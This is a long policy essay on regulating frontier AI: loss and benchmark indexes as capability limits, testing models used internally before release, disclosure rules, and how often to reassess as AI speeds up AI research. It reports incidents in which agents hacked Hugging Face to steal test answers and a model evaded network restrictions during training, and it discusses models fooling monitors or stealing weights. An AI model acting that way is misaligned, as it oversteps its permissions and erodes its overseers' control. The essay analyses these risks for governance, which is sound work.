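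One practical advantage of loss is that developers can measure it early, on the model that comes out of pretraining (the first stage of training), and can use it to forecast how strong a model will be. This gives a regulator some of the advance notice that makes compute thresholds attractive.

Comparing companies is harder because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, scores depend on the data and on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. In the example above, if another company's tokenizer divided the same text into three tokens, and its model gave the whole text the same probability of 1/64, the perplexity would be the cube root of 64, which is 4. The second model would look much worse even though it predicted the text equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this, but companies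 would still need to test on the same text. OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code, so outsiders can compare the shapes of their curves but not the levels.

### OpenAI's proposal for evolving limits

In a statement of November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each level. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as a shared measure, which they called their "closest approximation of model IQ".

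They want to limit capability itself because they don't think good behavior would be enough. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports their claim that even a perfectly aligned system "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding. This is a problem for both premise 2 and premise 3. A test for bioweapons would not detect the danger they describe, and neither would a test for sabotage if the system really were aligned.

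The proposal leaves out most of what a regulator would need. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Pachocki's essay is a little more concrete. Companies would agree not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached a particular milestone. But without a number for the limit and a test for the milestone, it is impossible to know whether the rule would ever have stopped a company.

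### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit.

His main objection is that loss doesn't measure what happens after pretraining, when reinforcement learning teaches a model skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Most of the figures below come from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), and the last column adds Epoch's public scores.

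| OpenAI model | Loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher on Anthropic's index. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss indicates the least a model is likely to be able to do, not the most.

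OpenAI's longer record supports him. Mowshowitz observes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Epoch's public score rose by 27 points over the same period, so companies that watched only loss would have thought very little was happening.

Kaplan also thinks a limit on loss would be easy to evade. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), he argues that a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training methods so that the measured loss got worse but the model did not get any weaker.

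Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward smaller models with more reinforcement learning. He warns that this "may be a more dangerous path", because reinforcement learning can reward behavior the developer didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

These are strong arguments against using loss alone, but Pachocki's limits would rest on "loss and other measurements", as Kaplan acknowledges. Kaplan would add a general score for the finished model, such as the Epoch index, direct tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is accelerating AI research. He also wants outside evaluators working inside the companies to check the numbers. So Kaplan keeps a role for general capability thresholds but doesn't think they are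 enough. His measure of acceleration goes beyond what the downstream view allows, because it measures the research itself.

### Whether a high score means danger

A general score is useful to a regulator only if it tracks danger reasonably well, and different dangers don't always rise together. Claude Mythos Preview was a major advance in hacking, but Anthropic judged its risk from known biological and chemical weapons to be similar to its predecessor's. A jump in a general score would have been a good reason to test the model but wouldn't have shown which danger had grown.

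A single number can also hide a sudden gain in one area. In an average of 40 benchmarks, a 40-point improvement on one raises the average by only one point. Epoch's formula is more sophisticated than an average, but it also reduces each model to one value of C. A model with a dangerous specialty and a mediocre model with no specialty could get similar scores.

Loss has a related weakness. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI can now see in hindsight that models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. Nobody knows what will appear at 0.70, so a government that set its next limit there would be guessing about the dangers on either side of it.

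A defender of the downstream view has a good answer to much of this. Premise 3 is only about scope, and a threshold that decides which models to assess doesn't have to track danger precisely. It only has to be low enough that every dangerous model exceeds it. Biological and cyber assessments can then identify which of those models are dangerous. The drawback is that evaluators would also have to assess many harmless models, including some from companies well behind the frontier.

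This answer works best for general-purpose models, because helping with a complicated attack usually takes a fairly capable one. It doesn't work for a model that can only design viruses, which might do badly on most of the benchmarks in an index or be unable to take them. A law would need a separate rule for such models, like the lower compute threshold for biological models in President Biden's order. The answer also assumes that the threshold will start low and stay low, even as more companies pass it and complain about the cost.

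### Why two indexes can disagree

Even evaluators using similar methods can disagree about how fast general capability is rising. As of August 2026, Anthropic's own benchmarking showed that progress had sped up, while Epoch's public index did not. Epoch found a single change of pace, from 6 points a year to 14, when the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and its record scores have fit a straight line since then. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, puts the recent rise in Anthropic's index at about 29 points a year, based on a reading of METR's chart.

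The two indexes use different tests. According to the online note *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch's method and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The note warns against comparing scores directly because few results connect the internal data to the public data. But the indexes agree to within two points on the four OpenAI models in the table above, so different scales alone probably can't explain why one trend is twice as steep.

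Another reason is that the public index uses released models and dates each one by its release. Epoch's data for this trend don't include Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public. No model in those data beat Claude Fable 5 between its release on June 9 and the end of August. But Kaplan's charts include unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November, and the November one scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model.

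A delay before release doesn't necessarily make the public trend less steep, though. If every model came out three months after its developer finished it, the public trend would lag by three months but rise just as fast. It would rise more slowly only if the delays were getting longer, or if progress had sped up too recently for the results to be public. dprkay also found two internal models on METR's chart that scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models with the same dates, a lead of about three weeks at the recent pace of progress. Unreleased models are therefore probably only part of the explanation.

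The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Epoch's trend follows the best public model from any company, while Anthropic's follows only its own models. In 2024 OpenAI sped up and took the lead, so Epoch's trend mostly reflected OpenAI's progress. Anthropic sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, but its gains didn't set new records until it caught up. On this account, Anthropic's change of pace is visible in the public data when the companies are plotted separately. Large-scale reinforcement learning could also have caused both speedups, and Anthropic may have adopted it later. That would be less alarming than AI agents speeding up the research.

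These explanations are hard to tell apart with so little data. Epoch's recent trend is based on 13 record-setting models, and dprkay warns that the error bars on Anthropic's index are large enough for the apparent changes of slope to be noise. Benchmark designers also write new tests in response to new models, which might make any index look straighter than the underlying progress. A regulator who looked only at the industry-wide public trend in August would have missed the change at Anthropic. Plotting the company's released models separately could have revealed it, but only internal scores would have covered the unreleased ones.

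### How soon the next level arrives

Even if a general score measured capability perfectly, a threshold based on it would show only that a model has reached a certain level, not how long governments and companies have before a model reaches the next one.

OpenAI's loss figures show how much this can vary. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Suppose a regulator had set its limits 0.05 apart:

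- at the earlier rate, 0.05 ÷ 0.022 ≈ 2.3 years between limits
- at the later rate, 0.05 ÷ 0.156 ≈ 0.32 years, or just under four months

A vaccine that takes a year to develop would be ready long before the next limit is reached in the slow case, but about eight months after it in the fast case. The sevenfold change is uncertain because OpenAI's test uses only a small amount of text. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

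A binding limit of the kind OpenAI proposes would partly solve the problem. A threshold that only triggers tests and paperwork wouldn't slow a company down, but if the company had to wait at each level until its safeguards were ready, its speed in getting there would matter less. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), summarizing Anthropic's objections, notes that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train models. Pachocki expects that a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. If a company made those discoveries while waiting at one limit, it might reach the next almost as soon as it was allowed to continue.

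## Models used inside the company before release

A company that waits at a capability limit can keep using the models it already has, including ones it has never released. Under premise 4 of the downstream view, each system is assessed before it can do harm. A model that does research inside the company would therefore have to be assessed before staff start using it, but companies and lawmakers have usually tied assessments to release.

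### Release as a trigger

Most products endanger people only once customers have them, so a manufacturer can leave safety tests until shortly before it sells the product. METR's post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) gives the examples of crash tests for cars, choking tests for toys and clinical trials for medical devices. The same timing makes sense for AI if most of the harm comes from malicious customers or from very large numbers of people using a model. Most safety frameworks at the time, and METR's own earlier work, also focused on testing models shortly before release.

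METR argues that a powerful model can endanger the public before it is released, because thieves might steal its weights, employees might misuse it, or the model might pursue goals that nobody intended. Testing before release does little about these risks if the company is already using the model. A company can respond to customer misuse by withdrawing the model, but that doesn't prevent theft, which is a risk as soon as the weights exist. METR compares this with research on dangerous pathogens, where laboratories need strong security long before anyone uses the results. It supports testing before release, but also wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

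Automated research makes release an even worse trigger for evaluation. A company could train one model, have it work for four months on the design of a second, and release only the second. Under a rule triggered by release, evaluators would examine only the second model, though the first may have prepared the training data and written some of the tests. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of release for this reason. How a company uses its internal models affects which products it will have later, and how soon.

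Flaws can also pass from the research into the product. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that a company may have to retrain a model to remove a flaw that AI agents introduced during development, and may not be able to detect the flaw at all.

### How long companies use models first

Pistillo (2026) writes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary, that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. For more recent models, Pistillo cites company documents showing that Anthropic used several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 internally during the later stages of training and made substantial use of Opus 4.7 before release. OpenAI did the same with an unfinished version of GPT-5.5.

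*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) says that leading companies typically use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, was used internally for six weeks before Anthropic announced it. The public first got a model of that class on June 9, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, 15 weeks after its staff had started using such models. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 came with safeguards that passed risky requests to a weaker model.

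Six weeks is short for a person's research project, but a company can run many copies of a model at once, so the model could do a lot of work before a release-based test was due. If a company kept 30,000 agents busy for six weeks, as Anthropic did later in the year, they would accumulate about 1.26 million agent-days, or roughly 3,450 agent-years. This is not equivalent to thousands of years of human research, because many agents do routine work or wait for experiments to finish.

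### Which rules reach internal use

Several recent laws and proposals mention internal use, but they mostly require companies to describe or summarize their own assessments. None of the laws and proposals below clearly requires an independent test before a company starts using a model internally.

| Rule | What it requires | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use, and summaries of the company's assessments of that risk | The public sees the framework, and the state receives the summaries | Summaries every quarter |
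| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework that applies to internal models, and private reports | The public sees the framework, and the state receives the reports | Reports at intervals |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text (not law) | An account of how the company reviews risk assessments when deciding on internal use, and a summary of the risks from that use | The public sees the account, and the Commerce Department receives the summary | Summaries at intervals |
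| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A risk assessment, and a description of the model's past and expected uses, including in AI development | The EU's AI Office | Before the model goes on the market, with any earlier duties in dispute |
| US access arrangement, June 2026 | Voluntary access to the model | The federal government | Up to 30 days before release |

Fist and colleagues note that neither of the two state laws requires any disclosure specific to automated research. A company could therefore send California a summary of its internal risks without saying how much of its research was done by AI. Quarterly summaries may also arrive late. Mythos Preview's six weeks of unannounced internal use could have fallen between two of them.

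The July text of the FRONTIER Act comes closer to requiring a decision before internal use begins, because the company would have to explain how risk assessments affect that decision. But the company would still assess the risks itself, and the bill's training-compute threshold would exclude some efficient models.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would define "deployment" to include internal use. Federal minimum standards would then apply whether the model's users were customers or employees. Government examiners would check compliance, and companies would confidentially report on how far they had automated their research. In an emergency, senior officials could halt internal use for 72 hours and then ask a court for more time.

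Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use. Pistillo calls it an open question and sets out arguments on both sides. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system "into service", which might include systems they build for their own staff. It also applies to organizations in the EU that use AI systems, and in some cases to systems whose output people use there. Those provisions matter because most leading developers are American.

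Two exemptions, however, may exclude some internal use from the Act. The first is for systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. The second is for research, testing and development activity before a system or model goes on the market or into service. A model that both designs experiments and drafts contracts for the legal department probably isn't "solely" for research, but a model used only for AI research has a much stronger claim to the first exemption. If courts accepted that claim, the Act would be least likely to cover the internal use that matters most for acceleration. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* lists this unclear boundary between exempt research and regulated deployment as the first of three gaps in current rules.

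Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company must tell the AI Office in its model report how it has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The report is due before the model goes on the market, but by then the model may have been doing research for months. A company may not need to report on a model that it never puts on the market.

The voluntary framework that President Trump's executive order called for in June 2026 has the same limitation. It would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, which is useful for cyber defense but much less so for overseeing research. Thirty days before GPT-4's release, OpenAI had already been using it for about five months.

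The arrangement may be less voluntary than the order implies. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. ARI says the administration regularly blocks releases based on unspecified criteria. Even a strict licensing system would miss a research model that its developer never planned to release.

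### The OpenAI incident

In July 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face tested the state laws. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, so researchers had turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber work. About 700 agents joined the attack to try to steal the answers to OpenAI's test, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI explained its role five days later.

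OpenAI may have had no legal duty in California or New York to say anything. Fist and colleagues conclude that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required disclosure. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, are a little less certain. They explain that both laws, along with Illinois's SB 315, use the same definition of a reportable "critical safety incident". Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as injury or very large financial losses. The fourth category has three conditions:

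- The model uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
- This happens outside a test designed to bring out that behavior.
- The way it happens demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena think the incident might meet the first two conditions but is least likely to meet the third, since it caused little financial damage and no injuries. Jonathan Snow, a California emergency official, told a state hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or a greater risk until they have a report to investigate.

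OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office about the incident, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. It has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. Its proposal, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, would require developers to monitor for models that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. This requirement would cover what happened to Hugging Face, but it doesn't seem to cover an agent that falsifies its own developer's safety experiments. An expert suggested to Fortune (2026) that the request might also help OpenAI keep its lead by creating an obstacle for competitors.

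The incident is a problem for premise 4 because the agents did the harm during a cyber assessment, the kind of test that is supposed to come before any harm. Running the test meant giving a capable system hard tasks and fewer safeguards than usual. Companies should still test, but they need strong isolation and monitoring before they test a dangerous model, and they can't base those precautions entirely on results they don't have yet.

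### What companies could disclose

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes more detailed disclosures than current laws require. It defines an internally deployed model as one that performs "privileged tasks" such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining the systems used for development. The definition includes models the company has also released, so a company couldn't avoid disclosure by selling access to a model it uses for research.

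The disclosures fall into four categories:

| Category | Examples of what a company would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research and engineering; the share of the company's internal AI computing that goes to these models; differences from its public models |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction; what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews |
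| Safety measures | How the company monitors the models; whether it has checked if they can fool the monitors |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; what the company does after worrying behavior |

The usage category is especially relevant to automated research. Two companies could have identical models but use them differently. The first might run its model for a few minutes at a time under supervision, while the second lets its model run for days and change the training process without expert review. Both models would get the same scores in a biological or cyber assessment, but information about their use would show that the second company depended much more on its model being safe.

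Disclosing information about computing power could reveal a company's plans, and news that one company had moved a large share of its computing to internal research might push rivals to do the same. Publishing details about monitoring could help a misaligned model evade it. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest publishing general summaries and giving sensitive details only to regulators or trusted outside experts. Companies would update their test scores after each major change to an internal model, and at least every 90 days.

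Much of this seems practical, because companies already publish some of it. OpenAI has said its researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex releases. Outside access can also reveal problems the company missed. Charnock and colleagues cite the example of David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

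However, disclosing a practice does not show whether it is adequate. A company could accurately report that experts reviewed 5% of the changes to its training process, but the report would have no direct effect without a rule about how much review is enough. It would mainly help regulators decide what to investigate.

### Assessing models before internal use

The downstream view can also apply to models before release. Companies could run the same biological, cyber and autonomy assessments before employees start using a model, and lawmakers could require them to do so. Premise 4 would then cover internal models as well as products.

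Two leading companies have already moved in this direction. Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a new version of a model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour review before the model could work as an agent on internal systems. A small group ran about a dozen sets of tests, checking, for example, whether the model would try to steal its own weights and how it responded to a week of real staff requests to coding agents. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and research leaders approved internal use.

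The review missed the most concerning behavior Anthropic eventually saw from the model, which emerged only in monitored internal use. Anthropic says this was because its automated tests couldn't easily imitate very long tasks, the worst behavior was rare, and the deadline encouraged testers to look for blatant problems. Because only a small group had access to the model, it was also used for fewer kinds of work than it would have been across the company.

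Rare behavior is hard to catch in any short review. If a model misbehaves in a fraction q of its tasks, the chance of seeing this at least once in n tests is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Anthropic's later monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, 1,000 tests would have a 9.5% chance of revealing an attempt, and testers would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. They can improve these odds by creating situations where the model is more likely to misbehave. But a company with thousands of agents could easily generate more work in a day than its testers had examined.

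OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a stricter process, which OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face incident and after finding that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability. Astra models had to pass alignment evaluations before internal use, then go through a period of restricted access before becoming widely available as coding agents. A monitoring system alerts people who can stop the work. OpenAI also paused any work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements, so some of that work must have begun before the safeguards were in place.

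A full assessment before internal use would delay work much longer than a 24-hour review. Trials with human participants can take weeks, and a company may use several versions of a model during training. If each version needed a full assessment, staff might spend much of the development period waiting. Anthropic's staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview. At that rate, someone who waited a week for the model would lose up to three weeks' worth of extra work. The actual loss would be smaller because they could use the previous model in the meantime, but a company that waited could still fall behind one that didn't.

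As a compromise, a company could review a model quickly, then allow limited use under close monitoring, and finish the full assessment before giving the model wider access. Lawmakers would have to set minimum standards for each stage. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has an incentive to assess less if it has to report only what its risk assessments find and no rule sets how thorough they must be. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) favors assessing the whole company periodically over testing individual models at release, at least for risks from misalignment. METR's pilot earlier that year showed that this is feasible, because all four participating companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI.

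Even a thorough test at the start of internal use wouldn't show how much the model would speed up research. That depends on how many copies the company runs and which decisions it delegates to them, both of which can change after the test. The test also wouldn't show whether people still understood the work. To check this, Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors pick an important piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, development that depended on the work would stop until they could. This rule would govern how the company does research, so it goes beyond the downstream view.

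Some harm could also come before internal use begins. During training, Mythos Preview got around network restrictions in about 0.01% of episodes to download data that made its tasks easier. In every case Anthropic observed, it used the access only to complete the task. Companies can test early versions of a model during training, but they can't finish assessing abilities the model is still acquiring. At that stage, they have to rely mostly on isolation and monitoring.

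## Growth in capability between two assessments

A company can't run a full risk assessment every day, even if it assesses each model before its staff use it. Between full assessments, its models keep improving through further training, better tools and new versions. The assessment interval is the time, or the growth in effective compute, between one full assessment and the next. If capability can go from harmless to dangerous within one interval, premise 4 fails even when the company follows all its own rules.

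### When companies have to assess again

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers all released models, plus any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated R&D significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. It always covers internal models that do large-scale, fully autonomous research.

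Anthropic must do an extra analysis between reports when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analyzed. It must also do one when it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated R&D. It then has 30 days from that finding to publish the analysis, but the finding could come long after staff began using the model. The rule for internal models also doesn't mention biological weapons, so Anthropic could wait until the next regular report to analyze a sudden gain in that domain.

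OpenAI and Google have tied assessments more to events than to dates. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for an assessment when the company plans to release a frontier model, when an agent used only internally substantially advances the frontier, or when a minor update turns out to be unexpectedly capable. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google promised regular tests but set no interval. It designed the alert level for these tests to flag a model that might become dangerous before the next round, and said it might test more often if progress became too fast for its safety buffer.

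Outside review adds further delay. Anthropic's August report described its models as of July 15. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out 16 weeks after that date and found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

### Intervals measured in effective compute

A calendar interval stays the same length however fast progress becomes. Some earlier policies used effective compute instead. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for new evaluations at every twofold increase, Anthropic's 2024 policy set the figure at fourfold, and Google's 2024 framework aimed for sixfold. If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, and the policy requires an assessment after every k-fold increase, then:

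months between assessments = 12 × ln(k) / ln(G)

Anthropic illustrates a doubled rate of progress with the same numbers as the earlier example on compute thresholds, a 9-fold gain in effective compute that becomes an 81-fold gain. At those rates, the intervals would be:

| Assess after effective compute grows by | At 9× a year | At 81× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| 4× | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
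| 6× | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

When progress doubles, the interval halves, and nobody has to amend the policy. This is a real advantage over Anthropic's current calendar rule.

Growth in effective compute is hard to measure. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the growth between two models by a hypothetical experiment, in which a team tries to match the newer model using the algorithms available when the older one was developed, with about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. The growth is how much more compute the team would have needed. No company is likely to run this experiment at full size, because training a model with outdated methods would be very expensive.

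Companies therefore have to estimate how much their algorithms have improved, and automated research makes a bad estimate more likely. Suppose a company triples its raw compute each year and thinks its efficiency also triples, when efficiency is really rising 27-fold. If the rule requires an assessment each time effective compute grows fourfold, the company would schedule the next one after 7.6 months, when effective compute would actually have grown 16-fold. A calendar rule doesn't depend on this estimate, so a sensible policy might use both rules and require an assessment when either is triggered.

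### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The safe interval between assessments depends on how fast capability is growing. The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, which published its assessment of acceleration at Anthropic on November 5. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

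Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and the estimate varies a lot with the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2×, with 1.3× or 3× unsurprising |
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
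| The same index, with other choices of method | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The third row gives more reason for caution, because 1.1× would be almost no acceleration, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative methods fit the data about equally well. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look larger than it was. METR's judgment of "about twice" depends partly on other evidence that isn't public.

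METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them, but another named hiring as probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers saw "signs of life".

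Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe in public, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. A regulator would need this information to set an interval in effective compute. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions on commercial grounds, while conceding that they would make METR's conclusions harder for outsiders to verify. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

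A small experiment avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on a company's records. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The two models were released about four months apart, less than Anthropic's longest interval between reports. But the pilot used a single task, and one where a computer can check the result.

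### Time horizons

METR also measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if an AI system completes it in 50% of attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

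At that rate, horizons would have more than doubled in the 16 weeks between the date of the models in Anthropic's August report and METR's review of its section on automated R&D. They would have grown by about 60% during the 11 weeks METR spent at the company.

### How much faster the researchers must be

Doubled progress may imply a much larger change in the researchers' own work. Ajeya Cotra (2026) works backward from METR's estimate in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

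Cotra reasons that if training compute grows no faster than before, all the acceleration has to come from better algorithms. In the earlier example, algorithmic progress therefore had to be three times as fast as usual. To allow for uncertainty, she assumes it is two to three times as fast.

Researchers' labor is only one of the things that produce better algorithms, because people also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labor and experiment compute matter equally:

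speed of algorithmic progress ∝ labor^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, effective labor has to increase by the square of the speedup. A speedup of 2 to 3 times therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much effective labor.

Her last step allows for diminishing returns. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, and faster progress uses them up sooner, so labor has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that the figure is about 10 after several months of accelerated progress. She compares this to a bubble in which Anthropic's researchers live through ten days for every day outside. If she is right, they would get five years of research time in the six months between risk reports.

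In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Brinsa notes that METR treated this as very loose evidence. People can easily overrate how much a new tool helps them, and an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still wait weeks for computing power.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) questions the assumption that experiment compute stayed on trend. If AI made researchers faster, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a version of the model with an exponent of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute. A speedup of 2 to 3 times then requires 3.5 to 7.4 times as much labor if experiment compute stays on trend, but only 2 to 4.2 times as much if experiment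 compute is twice its previous trend.

Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, since companies also use a lot of compute for experiments. However, the argument relies on what Anthropic had reason to do rather than on a public record of what it did. If the company bought the extra compute because AI had given its researchers more to test, AI is still responsible for some of the acceleration that compute produced.

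The cause of the acceleration matters for predicting whether it will last, but not for an assessment that is already scheduled. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks a doubling with no obvious shortage of computing power rules out the view that such shortages strictly limit progress, but that they could still slow it later. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

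### How large a margin would be enough

The safety margin is the distance between the capability level that triggers action and the level at which the danger is real. Suppose a model scores just below the level for action today. The company starts its next full assessment after I months, takes e months to complete it, and then needs r months to install the safeguards that the results call for. If capability doubles every d months, and the company continues to develop and use its models throughout, then:

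growth before the safeguards are ready = 2^((I + e + r) / d)

Suppose a company assesses its models every six months, and needs one month for testing and three months to install safeguards. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by 2^(10/3.6), or about 7 times, over those ten months. The company would therefore have to act when its models were at a seventh of the dangerous level.

If the pace doubled again, reducing d to 1.8 months, capability would grow 47-fold over the same ten months. Doubling the pace squares the growth factor, so a margin that seems ample at one pace can be far too small at twice that pace. The 1.8-month case is hypothetical, since the 3.6-month figure already includes any acceleration so far in public models.

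According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Taking that as roughly seven months, the growth for different intervals would be:

| Interval between assessments | Total delay | d = 7 months | d = 3.6 months | d = 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10 months | 2.7× | 7× | 47× |
| 3 months | 7 months | 2× | 3.8× | 15× |
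| 1 month | 5 months | 1.6× | 2.6× | 7× |
| None (constant testing) | 4 months | 1.5× | 2.2× | 4.7× |

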